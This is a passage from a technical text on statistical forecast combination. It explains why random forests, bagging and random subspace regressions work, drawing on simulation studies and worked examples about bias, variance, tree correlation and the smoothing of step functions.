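The directions of these changes are realistic, except that σ² does not always rise. In simulations, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *When do Random Forests work?*, found that random splitting lowered the correlation between trees at every noise level and nearly always raised squared bias. It raised the variance of single trees only when the signal was strong.

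### Breiman's argument

Breiman described the same trade-off in terms of the strength of the trees and the correlation between them. The argument starts with classification, where each tree votes for a class. The margin of a case is the share of votes for the right class minus the share for the most popular wrong one. The strength s is the average margin over all cases. A forest makes a mistake only when the margin is zero or less, which means at least s below its average. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of so large a deviation to the variance of the margin divided by s². Breiman shows that this variance is at most ρ̄(1 − s²), where ρ̄ is the average correlation between trees in how they vote between the right class and its main rival. The forest's error rate is therefore at most

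ρ̄(1 − s²)/s².

Breiman suggested the ratio ρ̄/s² as a guide; smaller values are better. One experiment used 1,000 weak inputs to sort cases into ten classes, so random guessing would be wrong 90 percent of the time.

| Inputs drawn per split | Error of a single tree | Strength s | Correlation ρ̄ | ρ̄/s² | Error of the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.069 | 0.012 | 2.5 | 10.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 0.91 | 3.0% |
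| 25 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 0.83 | 2.8% |

Trees that were wrong four times out of five formed a forest that was wrong about one time in nine, because their votes were almost uncorrelated. Drawing more inputs made the trees more correlated, but it also raised strength enough to outweigh this. The ratio ranks the three forests correctly, but the bound is of little use here because it allows an error rate of about 76 percent for the forest that achieved 2.8 percent. Breiman conceded that the bound was likely to be loose.

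For regression the result looks simpler. If the trees' average prediction equals the average outcome, then

forest error ≤ ρ̄ × tree error,

where both errors are mean squared errors and ρ̄ is now the correlation between the residuals of two trees, meaning the outcome minus each tree's prediction. The proof writes the squared error of an average as the average product of the residuals of two randomly drawn trees. It then defines ρ̄ as this quantity divided by the square of the trees' average root mean squared error. The inequality comes only from the fact that the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares. So the theorem is close to an identity. It names the two quantities that matter, but it can't tell a forecaster whether a smaller mtry will help.

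This ρ̄ also differs from the tree correlation ρ, because residuals include outcome noise and bias, which the trees share. If we add noise with variance 4 to the example above, a single bagged tree has an error of 9.0 and the forest has an error of 7.4, so ρ̄ is 0.82 although ρ is only 0.6. In the forest whose squared bias rises by 0.5, tree error rises to 9.9 but ρ̄ falls to 0.71, so forest error falls to about 7.0. If squared bias rises by 1.0, tree error is 10.4 and ρ̄ is 0.73, so forest error is slightly above 7.5. A ρ̄ of 0.7 in Breiman's formula therefore does not imply that the trees' predictions are that strongly correlated.

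On eight regression data sets, Breiman's estimates of ρ̄ ranged from 0.41 to 0.56. Forests had 6 to 13 percent lower error than bagging on seven of them and marginally higher error on the eighth, although Breiman wrote that forests were always better. The forests searched 25 random combinations of two inputs at each split, so random subsets of the original inputs can't account for all of the improvement. Breiman also observed that in regression, as the number of candidates per split grows, the correlation between trees rises only slowly while the error of single trees falls. Regression forests therefore need more candidates per split than classification forests, where one or two were often enough.

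### Subsets without trees

It is hard to tell how much of a forest's performance comes from the predictor subsets and how much from the trees. Econometricians have studied the subsets separately by averaging linear regressions. Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann (2013), in *Complete subset regressions*, run every possible regression that uses exactly k of K predictors and average the forecasts with equal weights. This is the ordinary regression on all K predictors when k = K, and the average of K one-predictor regressions when k = 1.

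If the predictors are uncorrelated and standardised, averaging the regressions multiplies each coefficient from the full regression by k/K. Each predictor appears in a fraction k/K of the regressions. Its coefficient in those is the same as in the full regression, because leaving out an uncorrelated predictor does not affect the others, and it is zero in the rest. With 5 predictors out of 20, every coefficient shrinks to a quarter of its size. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, has the same effect in this case.

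Write λ for k/K, and let S be the strength of the signal, defined as the number of observations times the sum of the squared true coefficients, divided by the noise variance. In large samples the error from estimation and shrinkage together is proportional to

λ²K + (1 − λ)²S.

The λ²K term is the variance, and the other term is the squared bias. With K = 10 and S = 4, the full regression scores 10 and a forecast that ignores the predictors scores 4. Subsets of three do better than both, scoring 0.90 + 1.96 = 2.86. The best subset size gets smaller as the signal weakens.

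Shrinking the weights on all component forecasts towards zero would be a poor idea, since the weights on good forecasts should add up to about one. But component forecasts are substantially correlated, which prevents most of the shrinkage. When a regression leaves out forecast B, the coefficient on forecast A rises to cover what the two have in common. Econometricians call this omitted variable bias and normally try to avoid it, but Elliott and colleagues point out that it can help a forecast.

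The retailer's original two forecasts, A and B, have a correlation of 0.85. Regressing the outcome on both gives them coefficients of 0.56 and 0.60. If the forecasts were uncorrelated, using random subsets of one forecast and averaging the regressions would halve these to 0.28 and 0.30. But the regressions on A alone and B alone have slopes of 1.07 and 1.08, so the averaged coefficients are half of these, 0.53 and 0.54. This is close to a simple average with a correction for bias. The averaged coefficients are also less sensitive to the restated quarter. When growth in quarter 3 changes from 3 to 4 percent, the coefficients of the full regression change to 0.31 and 0.84, but the averaged ones only change to 0.51 and 0.55.

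Together, the regressions in this example reduce to one set of fixed weights, which can't adapt to the situation as trees can.

Elliott and colleagues tested the method on quarterly US stock returns with 12 predictors. Subsets of two, three or four predictors had the lowest errors and beat a demanding benchmark, the equal-weighted average of all possible regressions of every size. The method also beat ridge regression, bagging and several other competitors when the researchers chose the subset size k at each date using only past performance.

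### Random draws from a large set

There are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 predictors from 100, so nobody can run every regression. Random subspace regression averages over a random sample of the subsets. In *Forecasting Using Random Subspace Methods*, Boot and Nibbering (2016) prove that the number of draws needed to come close to the full average grows only like p log p, where p is the number of predictors. For 100 predictors that is roughly 460 draws, and they used 1,000.

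They also derive upper limits on the forecast error. For uncorrelated predictors, and in the same units as the formula above, the error is at most

k + S(1 − k/p),

compared with p for the full regression. The bound is lower than p whenever S is below p, that is, when the average predictor contributes less signal than its coefficient costs to estimate. It is quite conservative. With p = 100, k = 20 and S = 50, it gives 60. For independent predictors Boot and Nibbering also have the exact value, which agrees with the formula of Elliott and colleagues and comes to 4 + 32 = 36. For correlated predictors, the bound depends on a blend of the true covariance matrix and one with all covariances set to zero. The true matrix gets a weight of (k − 1)/(p − 1), so regressions with one predictor ignore the correlations entirely and larger subsets take more account of them.

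The theory assumes that the predictors are weak, with coefficients that shrink towards zero as the record lengthens. Otherwise the bias from omitting predictors would eventually dominate, and the full regression would be best in a long enough record. Component forecasts only partly fit this assumption, because any one of them usually adds little to the rest, but together they predict the outcome well.

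Boot and Nibbering forecast each of 130 monthly US economic series from 1980 to 2014, using the others as predictors. Random subset regression was the most accurate of seven methods for 40 percent of the series, and it beat each established competitor on at least two thirds of them. But its average advantage was small. It reduced the mean squared error by an average of 7.7 percent relative to a model that uses only a series' own last four values, compared with 7.0 percent for ridge regression and 6.5 percent for the lasso, which drops some predictors altogether.

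*Random Subspace Local Projections* (2024) suggests three reasons why random subsets suit macroeconomic data. First, the variables are highly correlated, so those in a subset can stand in for the ones left out and the bias stays small. Second, records are short and noisy, which makes it risky to select a few predictors and discard the others. Third, many variables often matter. Panels of forecasters mostly share the first two features.

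### Random subsets of forecasts

The inputs in these studies were economic variables, whereas Kozyrev (2024), in *Forecast Combination and Interpretability Using Random Subspace*, applied the method to component forecasts. Kozyrev used each of 117 monthly US indicators to produce a separate nowcast of GDP growth, an estimate for the current quarter. Each nowcast came from a simple neural network that averages past values according to how closely they resemble the present. The combiner repeatedly drew k nowcasts at random, regressed past growth on them, and predicted the current quarter. It then averaged the predictions over many draws. The test covered 138 quarters, from the end of 1988 to the start of 2023.

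Kozyrev tried 50 versions, with subsets of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 nowcasts. The most accurate version first discarded nowcasts that had no clearly significant relation to past growth, then drew subsets of 10. The table gives errors as a fraction of those from a model that predicts growth from the previous quarter alone.

| Combiner, after discarding weak nowcasts | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
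|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.700 | 0.455 |
| Random subsets of 5 | 0.570 | 0.334 |
| Random subsets of 10 | 0.556 | 0.299 |
| Random subsets of 20 | 0.581 | 0.332 |

Subsets of ten reduced the mean absolute error by a fifth and the root mean squared error by a third relative to the median. Discarding nowcasts beforehand made little difference. With all 117 available, subsets of ten still had a mean absolute error of 0.561.

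Boot and Nibbering had recommended subsets of at least 20. Kozyrev offers two explanations for the difference: the record is too short to estimate many coefficients well, and each input is already a forecast of GDP growth, so a few inputs contain most of the information in the whole set. The second explanation should apply to most forecast combinations, which suggests starting with small subsets.

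These are large gains for a combination method, but they don't overturn the forecast combination puzzle. Some of the nowcasts were absurd. Those for the first quarter of 2023 ranged from below −400 percent to above 200 percent, which made their simple average useless, so Kozyrev compared the method with the median. A regression can give a wild nowcast a weight near zero, and the predictions from random subsets for that quarter all lay roughly between −0.5 and 2 percent. A panel of professional forecasters contains no such outliers, so a regression has less to correct. Kozyrev did not use the main US panel, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, because its members join and leave and many have short records. Kozyrev also found the best subset size by comparing all the versions on the same 138 quarters, so a forecaster who has to choose it in advance can expect a somewhat smaller gain.

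Plain random subspace regression treats all predictors alike when it draws subsets and estimates every coefficient without a penalty. In *Regularized Random Subspace Regressions*, Xiao and Cross (2026) steer the draws towards useful predictors, shrink the coefficients within each regression, or do both. In forecasts of US inflation, output, unemployment and the federal funds rate, these versions consistently beat the plain method, and doing both gave the most systematic gains. Cui and Hu (2025) keep the draws random but estimate weights for the resulting models instead of averaging them equally. Both approaches bring back some of the estimation that random subsets were meant to avoid, and Xiao and Cross's results suggest that some of it is worthwhile with a large set of economic predictors. Neither study combines component forecasts, which usually involves far fewer inputs.

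## When random splitting beats bagging, and why

Random splitting makes trees less alike and usually raises their bias, so it should beat bagging on some data and lose on others. But Breiman closed his 2001 paper on random forests by remarking that their accuracy suggests they "act to reduce bias", by a mechanism that was "not obvious". The textbook chapter on random forests credits variance reduction alone. Chen, Klusowski and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search*, review the work since then and find no complete consensus, and Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, still call the mechanism debated.

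Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers set the signal-to-noise ratio. If the best possible forecast explains a share R² of the outcome's variance, the ratio is R²/(1 − R²). A ratio of 0.05 means 5 percent of the variance is predictable, a ratio of 1 means 50 percent, and a ratio of 6 means 86 percent.

### Random splitting as regularisation

Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, argue that random splitting works much like the penalty in ridge regression. It makes the forest less flexible, which helps when the outcomes are noisy. They measure flexibility by degrees of freedom. If σ² is the noise variance and ŷᵢ is the fitted value for past outcome yᵢ, then

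df = (1/σ²) × Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ),

where the covariance is taken over repeated draws of the outcomes. The formula adds up how closely each fitted value follows its own outcome. The simple average ignores past outcomes, so it has zero degrees of freedom. The mean of n past outcomes has one, because each outcome has a covariance of σ²/n with the mean. A tree has one per leaf if the forecaster chooses the splits before seeing any outcomes, and it has n if every period gets its own leaf.

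Searching for the splits adds more variance. When the accountants restated growth in quarter 3, the retailer's stump switched to forecast B, and its fitted value for that quarter rose from 2.0 to 5.6. If the split had stayed at A = 3.5, the value would have risen only to 2.25.

Degrees of freedom matter because of an identity that Chen and colleagues use. Suppose new outcomes arrive at exactly the same inputs as those on record. The expected squared error of the fitted values is then

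expected training error + (2σ²/n) × df.

Removing one degree of freedom therefore reduces the variance of the predictions more when the noise variance is large. A less flexible forest also fits the predictable part of the outcome less well, but the error this adds does not grow with the noise.

Mentch and Zhou estimated the degrees of freedom of forests that considered a tenth, a third, two thirds or all of the inputs at each split. In all four simulated settings, and at every limit on the number of leaves, the degrees of freedom rose with the share of inputs considered. They then compared bagging with forests that considered a third of the inputs, at ten signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6. One setting was a linear model with 500 observations and 100 inputs, five relevant. The other three used a version of Friedman's first function with five relevant inputs and 200, 500 or 10,000 observations.

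Across 500 repetitions of each comparison, the forest was more accurate than bagging at low ratios in all four settings, but its advantage shrank as the ratio rose, and bagging eventually became more accurate. For Friedman's function, the forest stayed ahead up to higher ratios when it had more observations. In a separate experiment, the best mtry also rose with the ratio.

Mentch and Zhou took 15 real data sets and added artificial noise to the outcomes, with a variance of up to half the original variance. The forest's advantage over bagging grew with the noise on nearly all of them. Their graphs plot only the change in this advantage, starting from zero for every data set. The results are therefore good evidence that noise favours random splitting, but they don't show which method was better before the noise was added.

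The effect also appears in linear models. Mentch and Zhou built a linear counterpart of the random forest. It adds inputs to a regression one at a time, choosing each from a random third of the inputs, and averages the regressions over bootstrap samples. With 100 observations and 10 inputs, it beat the lasso at every signal-to-noise ratio they tried. They conclude that random forests do well in practice because many real data sets are noisy, and that ratios as high as 5 or 6 are extremely rare.

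### Equal degrees of freedom, unequal errors

If the gain came from having fewer degrees of freedom, reducing them in other ways should also help. Liu and Mazumder (2024), in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, tested this by limiting the number of leaves in bagged trees until the ensemble had the same degrees of freedom as a random forest. They used two functions from Mentch and Zhou's study, with 200 or 1,000 observations, and repeated the comparison 500 times at each signal-to-noise ratio. The random forest again beat ordinary bagging at low ratios, but bagging with fewer leaves did not beat ordinary bagging at any ratio.

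This is a strong objection to the idea that degrees of freedom are the whole explanation. But Liu and Mazumder tested only the amount of trimming that matched the forest, so a different amount might have helped.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) explain in *Why do Random Forests Work?* how two methods with equal degrees of freedom can have different errors. The identity above applies to new outcomes at old inputs, but a forecaster has to combine sets of forecasts that have not occurred before. If each tree gives every past period its own leaf and uses the full record instead of a bootstrap sample, its fitted value for a past period is that period's outcome. A single tree, a large bagged ensemble and a random forest therefore all have n degrees of freedom. Different trees may match a new set of forecasts to different past periods, and the forest averages those periods' outcomes. In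 simulations with 500 observations, forests of this kind predicted new points better than single trees with the same degrees of freedom.

Even with bootstrap sampling, single trees and forests of every size had the same average degrees of freedom for a given mtry, although their test errors clearly differed. Curth and colleagues prefer a different measure, n times the sum of the squared weights that a prediction gives to past outcomes. A prediction that copies one past outcome scores n, and one that averages two outcomes equally scores n/2. The forecaster can calculate this measure at new points, where it falls as the trees disagree more.

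Chen and colleagues add that random subsets can even raise the degrees of freedom. Their proofs concern linear regressions that add a fixed number of uncorrelated inputs one at a time, with a fresh random set of candidates at each step. When a few inputs have strong effects and the rest have none, ordinary selection picks the right inputs almost every time. A random candidate set sometimes leaves them out, so the procedure takes whichever irrelevant candidate best matches the noise.

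They also ran simulations with 1,000 observations and 100 correlated inputs, ten of them relevant. At ratios of 0.05 and 0.25, random subsets lowered both the degrees of freedom and the prediction error at every model size. At a ratio of 1, the subsets raised the degrees of freedom for models with about ten inputs. They raised prediction error at exactly ten inputs and lowered it at every other size. Forward selection resembles tree growing, but no one has yet proved comparable results for full random forests.

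Mentch and Zhou's pattern across noise levels has therefore held up on the functions they studied, while their explanation for it looks incomplete.

### Patterns hidden behind a dominant input

Liu and Mazumder also object that bagging can miss a pattern that random splitting finds. Their simplest example has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. The expected outcome equals X₁, except that it drops by 1 when X₂ lies between 0.60 and 0.65. The drop affects only 5 percent of observations, and a tree needs two cuts on X₂ to isolate it.

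A greedy tree gains little from the first of these cuts. In a very large sample, splitting X₁ in the middle reduces the mean squared error by 0.0625, while the best split on X₂, at 0.60, reduces it by only 0.00375. Halving a slice of X₁ divides the benefit of the next cut on X₁ by four, so the tree cuts X₁ into eight slices before a cut on X₂ reduces the error more. With 500 training observations, each slice holds about 62, and the tree has to find the band where the outcome drops separately in each slice, from about three observations in the band.

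If each split may use only one randomly drawn input, half of the trees have to cut X₂ first. After a cut at 0.60, the upper part contains the whole band, and a second cut at 0.65 reduces the mean squared error there by 0.109. Cutting X₁ would reduce it by only 0.0625, so the tree would now choose the X₂ cut even if both inputs were available. A tree that makes both X₂ cuts early isolates all 25 or so affected observations together.

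Liu and Mazumder simulated 1,000 observations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 and used half for training. Bagging had a mean squared test error of 0.046, and the random forest's was 0.029, or 37 percent lower. The forest beat bagging at every ratio, and its advantage was larger at high ratios, the reverse of the pattern Mentch and Zhou found. At low ratios the noise obscured the reduction in error, and the forest's smaller advantage there fits Mentch and Zhou's account.

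Revelas and colleagues also report a gain of 37 percent on the hidden pattern, but the match is a coincidence because the two figures have different denominators. In Liu and Mazumder's example, the fall of 0.017 is 37 percent of bagging's error but 59 percent of the forest's. About 0.022 of bagging's error is noise variance, which no method can remove, and the fall is about 70 percent of the rest.

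To separate bias from variance, Liu and Mazumder added two hidden patterns to each of Mentch and Zhou's functions and repeated the simulation 500 times. At a ratio of 6, considering a third of the inputs at each split instead of all of them lowered both squared bias and variance, but considering only one raised the bias substantially. Without the hidden patterns, random splitting lowered the variance but always raised the bias. At a ratio of 0.042, random splitting raised the bias even with the patterns.

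These results are consistent with the rule that averaging leaves bias unchanged, which means only that a forest has the same bias as its own trees. Random splitting changes how the trees grow, so it can raise or lower their bias.

However, the hidden patterns are extreme. In the two-input example, crossing a narrow band in X₂ changes the expected outcome by as much as moving X₁ across its whole range. A component forecast would probably not behave like this. The outcome normally rises with a useful forecast, so even one cut on that forecast should reveal part of the relationship.

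A simpler mechanism may matter more for combining forecasts. Mei, Fan and Lv (2024), in *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests*, describe a simulation in which random splitting lowered both squared bias and variance early in tree growth. Some trees split first on less important inputs, which makes them worse individually. But the forest as a whole uses more of the informative inputs, and two trees are less likely to omit the same one.

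Stumps show the effect on bias. Suppose A and B are independent forecasts distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the expected outcome is almost exactly their average, with slightly more weight on A. On a long record, every bagged stump splits on A at 0.5, so the ensemble's forecast doesn't depend on B, and its mean squared bias is 0.026. If each stump is restricted to one randomly drawn forecast, half of them split on A and half on B. The ensemble's forecast then depends on both, and the mean squared bias falls to 0.018. Deeper trees would split on both forecasts anyway, so the advantage shrinks as the trees get deeper.

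Chen and colleagues prove a related result for their regressions. They construct correlated inputs for which ordinary selection gets stuck with a poor set that no single swap can improve. Random candidate sets avoid this poor set on enough draws to lower the average training error. The examples contain no noise, so random subsets must have some benefit besides protection against noise. However, the inputs are designed to be difficult, and the result doesn't show how often real data look like that.

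### Weighing variance against bias

Revelas and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off, variance and squared bias. The table gives their results for a linear model with 100 observations and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, and adds the sum of the two.

| | Bagging | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree correlation | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Variance | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Squared bias | 0.66 | 1.13 |
| Variance plus squared bias | 1.72 | 1.66 |

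Random splitting halved the variance, nearly all of it by lowering the correlation between trees. With many trees, dividing the ensemble's variance by this correlation gives the variance of a single tree, which was between 7 and 8 for both methods, so the individual trees were about equally unstable. The squared bias rose by almost as much as the variance fell, which left the forest only slightly better than bagging.

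The forest beat bagging by 5.7 percent at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05 and trailed it by 6.3 percent at a ratio of 6, which agrees with Mentch and Zhou. In the decomposition, Revelas and colleagues found that the reduction in variance from random splitting tends to increase with the ratio, so it is generally smaller where the data are noisier. The forest still wins at low ratios because variance is then the larger part of the error for both methods, so a fall in variance affects the error more than a rise in bias.

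The choice of method matters little in an ordinary linear model. Over a range from almost pure noise to a very clear signal, the wrong method performed about 6 percent worse. The hidden pattern produced a much larger difference, but it was designed to produce one.

### Irrelevant, correlated and heavy-tailed inputs

Revelas and colleagues then held the ratio at a moderate level and changed the inputs. Random splitting was ineffective when many inputs were irrelevant, because bias dominated the error. It tended to help when the inputs were correlated, because variance dominated. It could increase bias when the inputs had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were common.

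Irrelevant inputs do harm when a split has nothing else to choose from. If only 5 of 20 inputs carry any information and the tree draws six candidates per split, 13 percent of its splits will have only irrelevant inputs to choose from. If it draws two, 55 percent will. When Liu and Mazumder added one, three or five random inputs to their functions with hidden patterns, the mtry that minimised bias rose with the number of irrelevant inputs. They warn that the usual default of a third of the inputs may be quite unsuitable for data with many irrelevant inputs.

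In the simulation by Mei, Fan and Lv, however, splits on irrelevant inputs also made the trees less correlated and lowered the variance. Whether the lower variance outweighs the bias depends on how many inputs are irrelevant and how noisy the outcomes are.

When inputs are correlated, a tree that cannot split on the best one can split on another in its place. Suppose two standardised forecasts, A and B, have the same distribution and are linearly related with correlation r, and the outcome depends only on A. A split on B then reduces squared error by r² times as much as the corresponding split on A. That is 72 percent as much at the retailer's correlation of 0.85, but only 9 percent at a correlation of 0.3. In the retailer's record, B also has information of its own, and its best first split achieves 82 percent of the reduction that A's does. Making A unavailable at a split therefore adds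 little bias but still makes the trees less alike.

The finding on heavy tails is harder to explain. One plausible reason is that extreme values are scarce, so a tree needs a well-placed split to separate them from ordinary ones. If the right input isn't among the candidates, the extreme observations may stay in a leaf with ordinary ones, which would pull their predictions towards the middle.

### What this implies for component forecasts

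Component forecasts are the kind of inputs that favour random splitting. They are usually highly correlated, and few of them are irrelevant in the sense used in these simulations. A mediocre forecast of inflation still rises and falls with inflation, even if it adds nothing to the others. A panel that included many weak indicators would be closer to the unfavourable case, as would one in which each forecaster covers only part of the outcome.

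The signal-to-noise ratio varies more from one application to another. A forecaster can estimate it roughly from the simple average. In the retailer's eight quarters, the outcomes have a total squared deviation of 36, and the simple average leaves 3.97 of it unexplained. The implied ratio is about 8, which is above the range in these studies. At the top of that range, bagging did at least as well as random splitting on smooth functions. The forecasts in this example are unusually accurate, and growth a year ahead or share returns would give a far lower ratio. Monthly sales with a strong seasonal pattern could give a high ratio, which would weaken the case for random splitting over bagging.

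Heavy tails in the forecasts put random splitting at a disadvantage. Economic forecasts bunch together in normal times and move sharply in a crisis, and forecasters care most about the crisis. Random splitting may have a lower average error than bagging over a long record but a higher error in the few quarters with extreme forecasts.

Random splitting may also help when a forecaster leaves the panel, which removes an input from the combination. Ma and Sun define feature instability as the mean squared change in a prediction when one input is removed, averaged over the inputs. They prove stability guarantees that strengthen as the random subsets of inputs get smaller, and they identify conditions under which random subsets make predictions more stable than using every input. If nearly all of a combiner's trees split first on the same forecaster, its predictions can change a lot when that forecaster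 leaves. Greater stability doesn't guarantee a smaller error, so this benefit is separate from any gain in accuracy.

With a short record of noisy, correlated component forecasts, a random forest will probably do somewhat better than bagging. This is an inference from simulations whose inputs were not forecasts and whose observations were independent. Consecutive quarters are not independent, so eighty of them usually contain less information than eighty independent observations. That probably raises the variance of both methods, which would favour random splitting further, but none of these studies tested this effect.

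## How averaging step functions produces a smoother response

Averaging trees smooths the combined forecast and reduces its variance. A single tree's forecast jumps at the tree's thresholds. The trees in a forest have different thresholds, so their jumps happen at different places and the average changes more gradually.

### One large jump becomes several small ones

In this example, five stumps split on the same component forecast f, at thresholds of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, each stump predicts growth of 1.5 percent when f is at or below its threshold and 3.0 percent when f is above it.

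| Component forecast f | Stumps that predict 3.0 | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 or less | 0 of 5 | 1.5 |
| above 1.8, up to 1.9 | 1 of 5 | 1.8 |
| above 1.9, up to 2.0 | 2 of 5 | 2.1 |
| above 2.0, up to 2.2 | 3 of 5 | 2.4 |
| above 2.2, up to 2.4 | 4 of 5 | 2.7 |
| above 2.4 | 5 of 5 | 3.0 |

Each stump has one jump of 1.5 points, while the average of the five stumps has five jumps of 0.3. If f rises from 1.95 to 2.05, the prediction from the stump with its threshold at 2.0 rises by 1.5 points, but the average rises by only 0.3.

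The average is still a step function, with more and smaller steps. For any number of such stumps, it equals 1.5 + 1.5 × S(f), where S(f) is the share of stumps whose threshold lies below f, so the response rises fastest where the thresholds cluster. More trees usually make the steps finer, but even a very large forest is piecewise constant, as *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (2023) points out.

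Taking the median of the five stumps instead of the mean would restore the full jump, at 2.0. Bühlmann reports that the median often improves regression trees slightly less than ordinary bagging does.

Averaging smooths the response only where the thresholds differ. In the retailer's record, forecast A never falls between 2.8 and 4.2. Three of the four bagged stumps grown on the original outcomes split at 3.5, in the middle of this gap. The fourth, whose sample lacks quarter 2, splits at 3.8. As A rises, the average of the four jumps by 3.1 points at 3.5 and by 0.9 points at 3.8, so it is barely smoother than a single stump. Short records have many gaps like this. Random splitting helps smooth the response because some trees split on B instead, so their predictions don't change when A crosses 3.5.

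### When the threshold is an estimate

In *Analyzing Bagging*, Bühlmann and Yu (2002) calculated how much this smoothing helps. They start with a simple predictor that equals 1 if the sample mean of n past outcomes is at or below a fixed number x, and 0 otherwise. Suppose x lies c standard errors above the true mean, and the sample mean lies Z standard errors above it, with Z negative if the sample mean is below the true mean. In a large sample, Z has a standard normal distribution. The predictor equals 1 when Z is at most c and jumps to 0 when Z exceeds c.

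Bagging replaces the estimated mean with many bootstrap means, which scatter around it with roughly the same standard error. The bagged prediction is the share of them at or below x, which is approximately

Φ(c − Z),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The jump has become a smooth S-shaped curve.

The predictor is most unstable when x equals the true mean (c = 0). Without bagging, it is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4. The bagged prediction is Φ(−Z), which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, a third of the unbagged variance. The next table applies their formulas at other distances. Bias is the gap between the bagged predictor's average and the unbagged predictor's average.

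| Distance c, in standard errors | Error without bagging | Variance with bagging | Squared bias with bagging | Error with bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0 | 0.0833 |
| 1 | 0.1335 | 0.0557 | 0.0066 | 0.0623 |
| 2 | 0.0222 | 0.0169 | 0.0031 | 0.0200 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.0002 | 0.0026 |

Bagging lowers the mean squared error within about 2.3 standard errors of the threshold. Further out, the unbagged predictor is almost always on the correct side, so bagging only adds error through the few bootstrap means that land on the wrong side, but this loss is tiny compared with the gain near the threshold. A longer record shrinks the standard error and so narrows the unstable region, but the unbagged variance at the threshold stays at 1/4.

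The same reasoning applies when a forecaster decides whether to keep a component forecast in a regression. Suppose the rule is to keep it only if its estimated coefficient is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. An estimate of 1.9 standard errors becomes zero, while an estimate of 2.1 is unchanged. Bagging turns these estimates into about 1.30 and 1.56, according to Bühlmann and Yu's formula. Bühlmann and Yu find that bagging helps substantially when the true coefficient is between one and three standard errors from zero, and hurts slightly when it is exactly zero.

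Bagging does not always help when a threshold is uncertain. Bühlmann and Yu also studied hinges, which are flat up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line. A small shift in a hinge's threshold changes the prediction only slightly, and bagging barely reduced the error. On the Los Angeles ozone data that Breiman had used, bagging did not improve MARS, a regression method built from hinges, but it did improve trees, making them about as accurate as unbagged MARS.

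### Why a tree's split point is hard to locate

The error of a sample mean of n observations shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many observations. Bühlmann and Yu prove that when the expected outcome changes smoothly with the input, the error of a stump's split point shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many.

A rough calculation explains this rate. At the best threshold, the expected outcome is halfway between the two leaf means, so an observation there fits equally well on either side. Near the threshold, putting an observation on the wrong side increases its expected squared error in proportion to its distance from the threshold. Misplacing the threshold by t puts a number of observations proportional to nt on the wrong side, and each adds error proportional to t, so the total rises in proportion to nt². Noise in the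 same observations changes the total in proportion to √(nt). The search can reliably reject the misplaced threshold only when nt² is larger than √(nt), which requires t to be larger than about n^(−1/3).

If the expected outcome jumped at the threshold, every misplaced observation would worsen the fit by about the same amount. Balancing nt against √(nt) then gives an error in the split point proportional to 1/n, which is much smaller than the error without a jump. The relationship between a component forecast and the outcome normally has no jump, but a tree fits one anyway, which is why split points are hard to locate.

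For such split points, the ordinary bootstrap fails in theory. The S-shaped curve above relied on bootstrap means varying around the estimate as the estimate varies around the truth. The n^(−1/3) result assumes that the inputs have a smooth distribution and that the expected outcome changes smoothly. Neither assumption holds for a bootstrap sample, because it is drawn from n separate recorded periods, so the bootstrap thresholds follow a different distribution. Bagging still varies the stumps' thresholds and smooths the response, but Bühlmann and Yu could not calculate the exact effect and left it open.

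They fixed the argument by drawing m of the n periods without replacement. If the observations are independent, such a subsample is a smaller sample from the original population, so the result for split points applies with m in place of n. The average over all possible subsamples is also a U-statistic, so by a standard result its variance is at most m/n times the variance of one tree grown on m observations. A point at the best threshold is equally likely to fall in either leaf, whether the stump is grown on half of a long record or all of it, so the two stumps are equally variable there. Averaging over half-samples therefore at least halves the variance at that point.

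Bühlmann and Yu checked this by simulating records with one input spread evenly between 0 and 1, an expected outcome of 2 + 3x, and noise with a variance of 1. The table gives mean squared errors over all values of the input.

| Observations | Single stump | Bagged stumps | Stumps on half-samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.244 | 0.172 | 0.170 |

The bootstrap did almost as well as subsampling, so its failure in theory seems to matter little in practice. The results for ten observations are relevant because splits deep in a tree are often based on ten or fewer. Every split creates its own unstable region, so large trees are more unstable than small ones. Bühlmann and Yu argue that the relative gain from averaging carries over to trees with several splits.

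The subsamples must not be too small. If m is a tiny fraction of n, the thresholds scatter so widely that the average near the best threshold is the midpoint between the two leaf means. The average then has almost no variance, but it also barely distinguishes between forecasts that clearly belong on different sides of the threshold.

### Smoothing and bias

Bühlmann and Yu measure error from the average or limiting prediction of single stumps, not from the true expected outcome, so their figures leave out the error from approximating the true response with a step. On a very long record, the stump in their simulation splits at 0.5 and predicts either 2.75 or 4.25, although the true response is a straight line. The mean squared difference between the stump and the line is 9 × 0.5²/12 = 0.19, more than twice the single stump's error of 0.076 in the table.

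They acknowledge that this choice of target favours the unbagged predictor. In the simple example where the threshold is a mean, the average prediction over many records is Φ(c) without bagging and Φ(c/√2) with it. The bagged curve is √2 times as wide because the bootstrap thresholds vary around an estimate that itself varies. They count the difference between the two curves as bias. But if the true relationship is a gentle slope, the wider curve can be closer to it. This explains how bagging lowered the bias of trees in Buja and Stuetzle's simulations with smooth relationships.

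This smoothing is consistent with the rule that averaging leaves bias unchanged. Each tree grown on a bootstrap sample has steps, but their positions vary from one record to another, so the average prediction of such a tree over many records is already smooth. Growing many trees brings the forecaster's actual response closer to that average.

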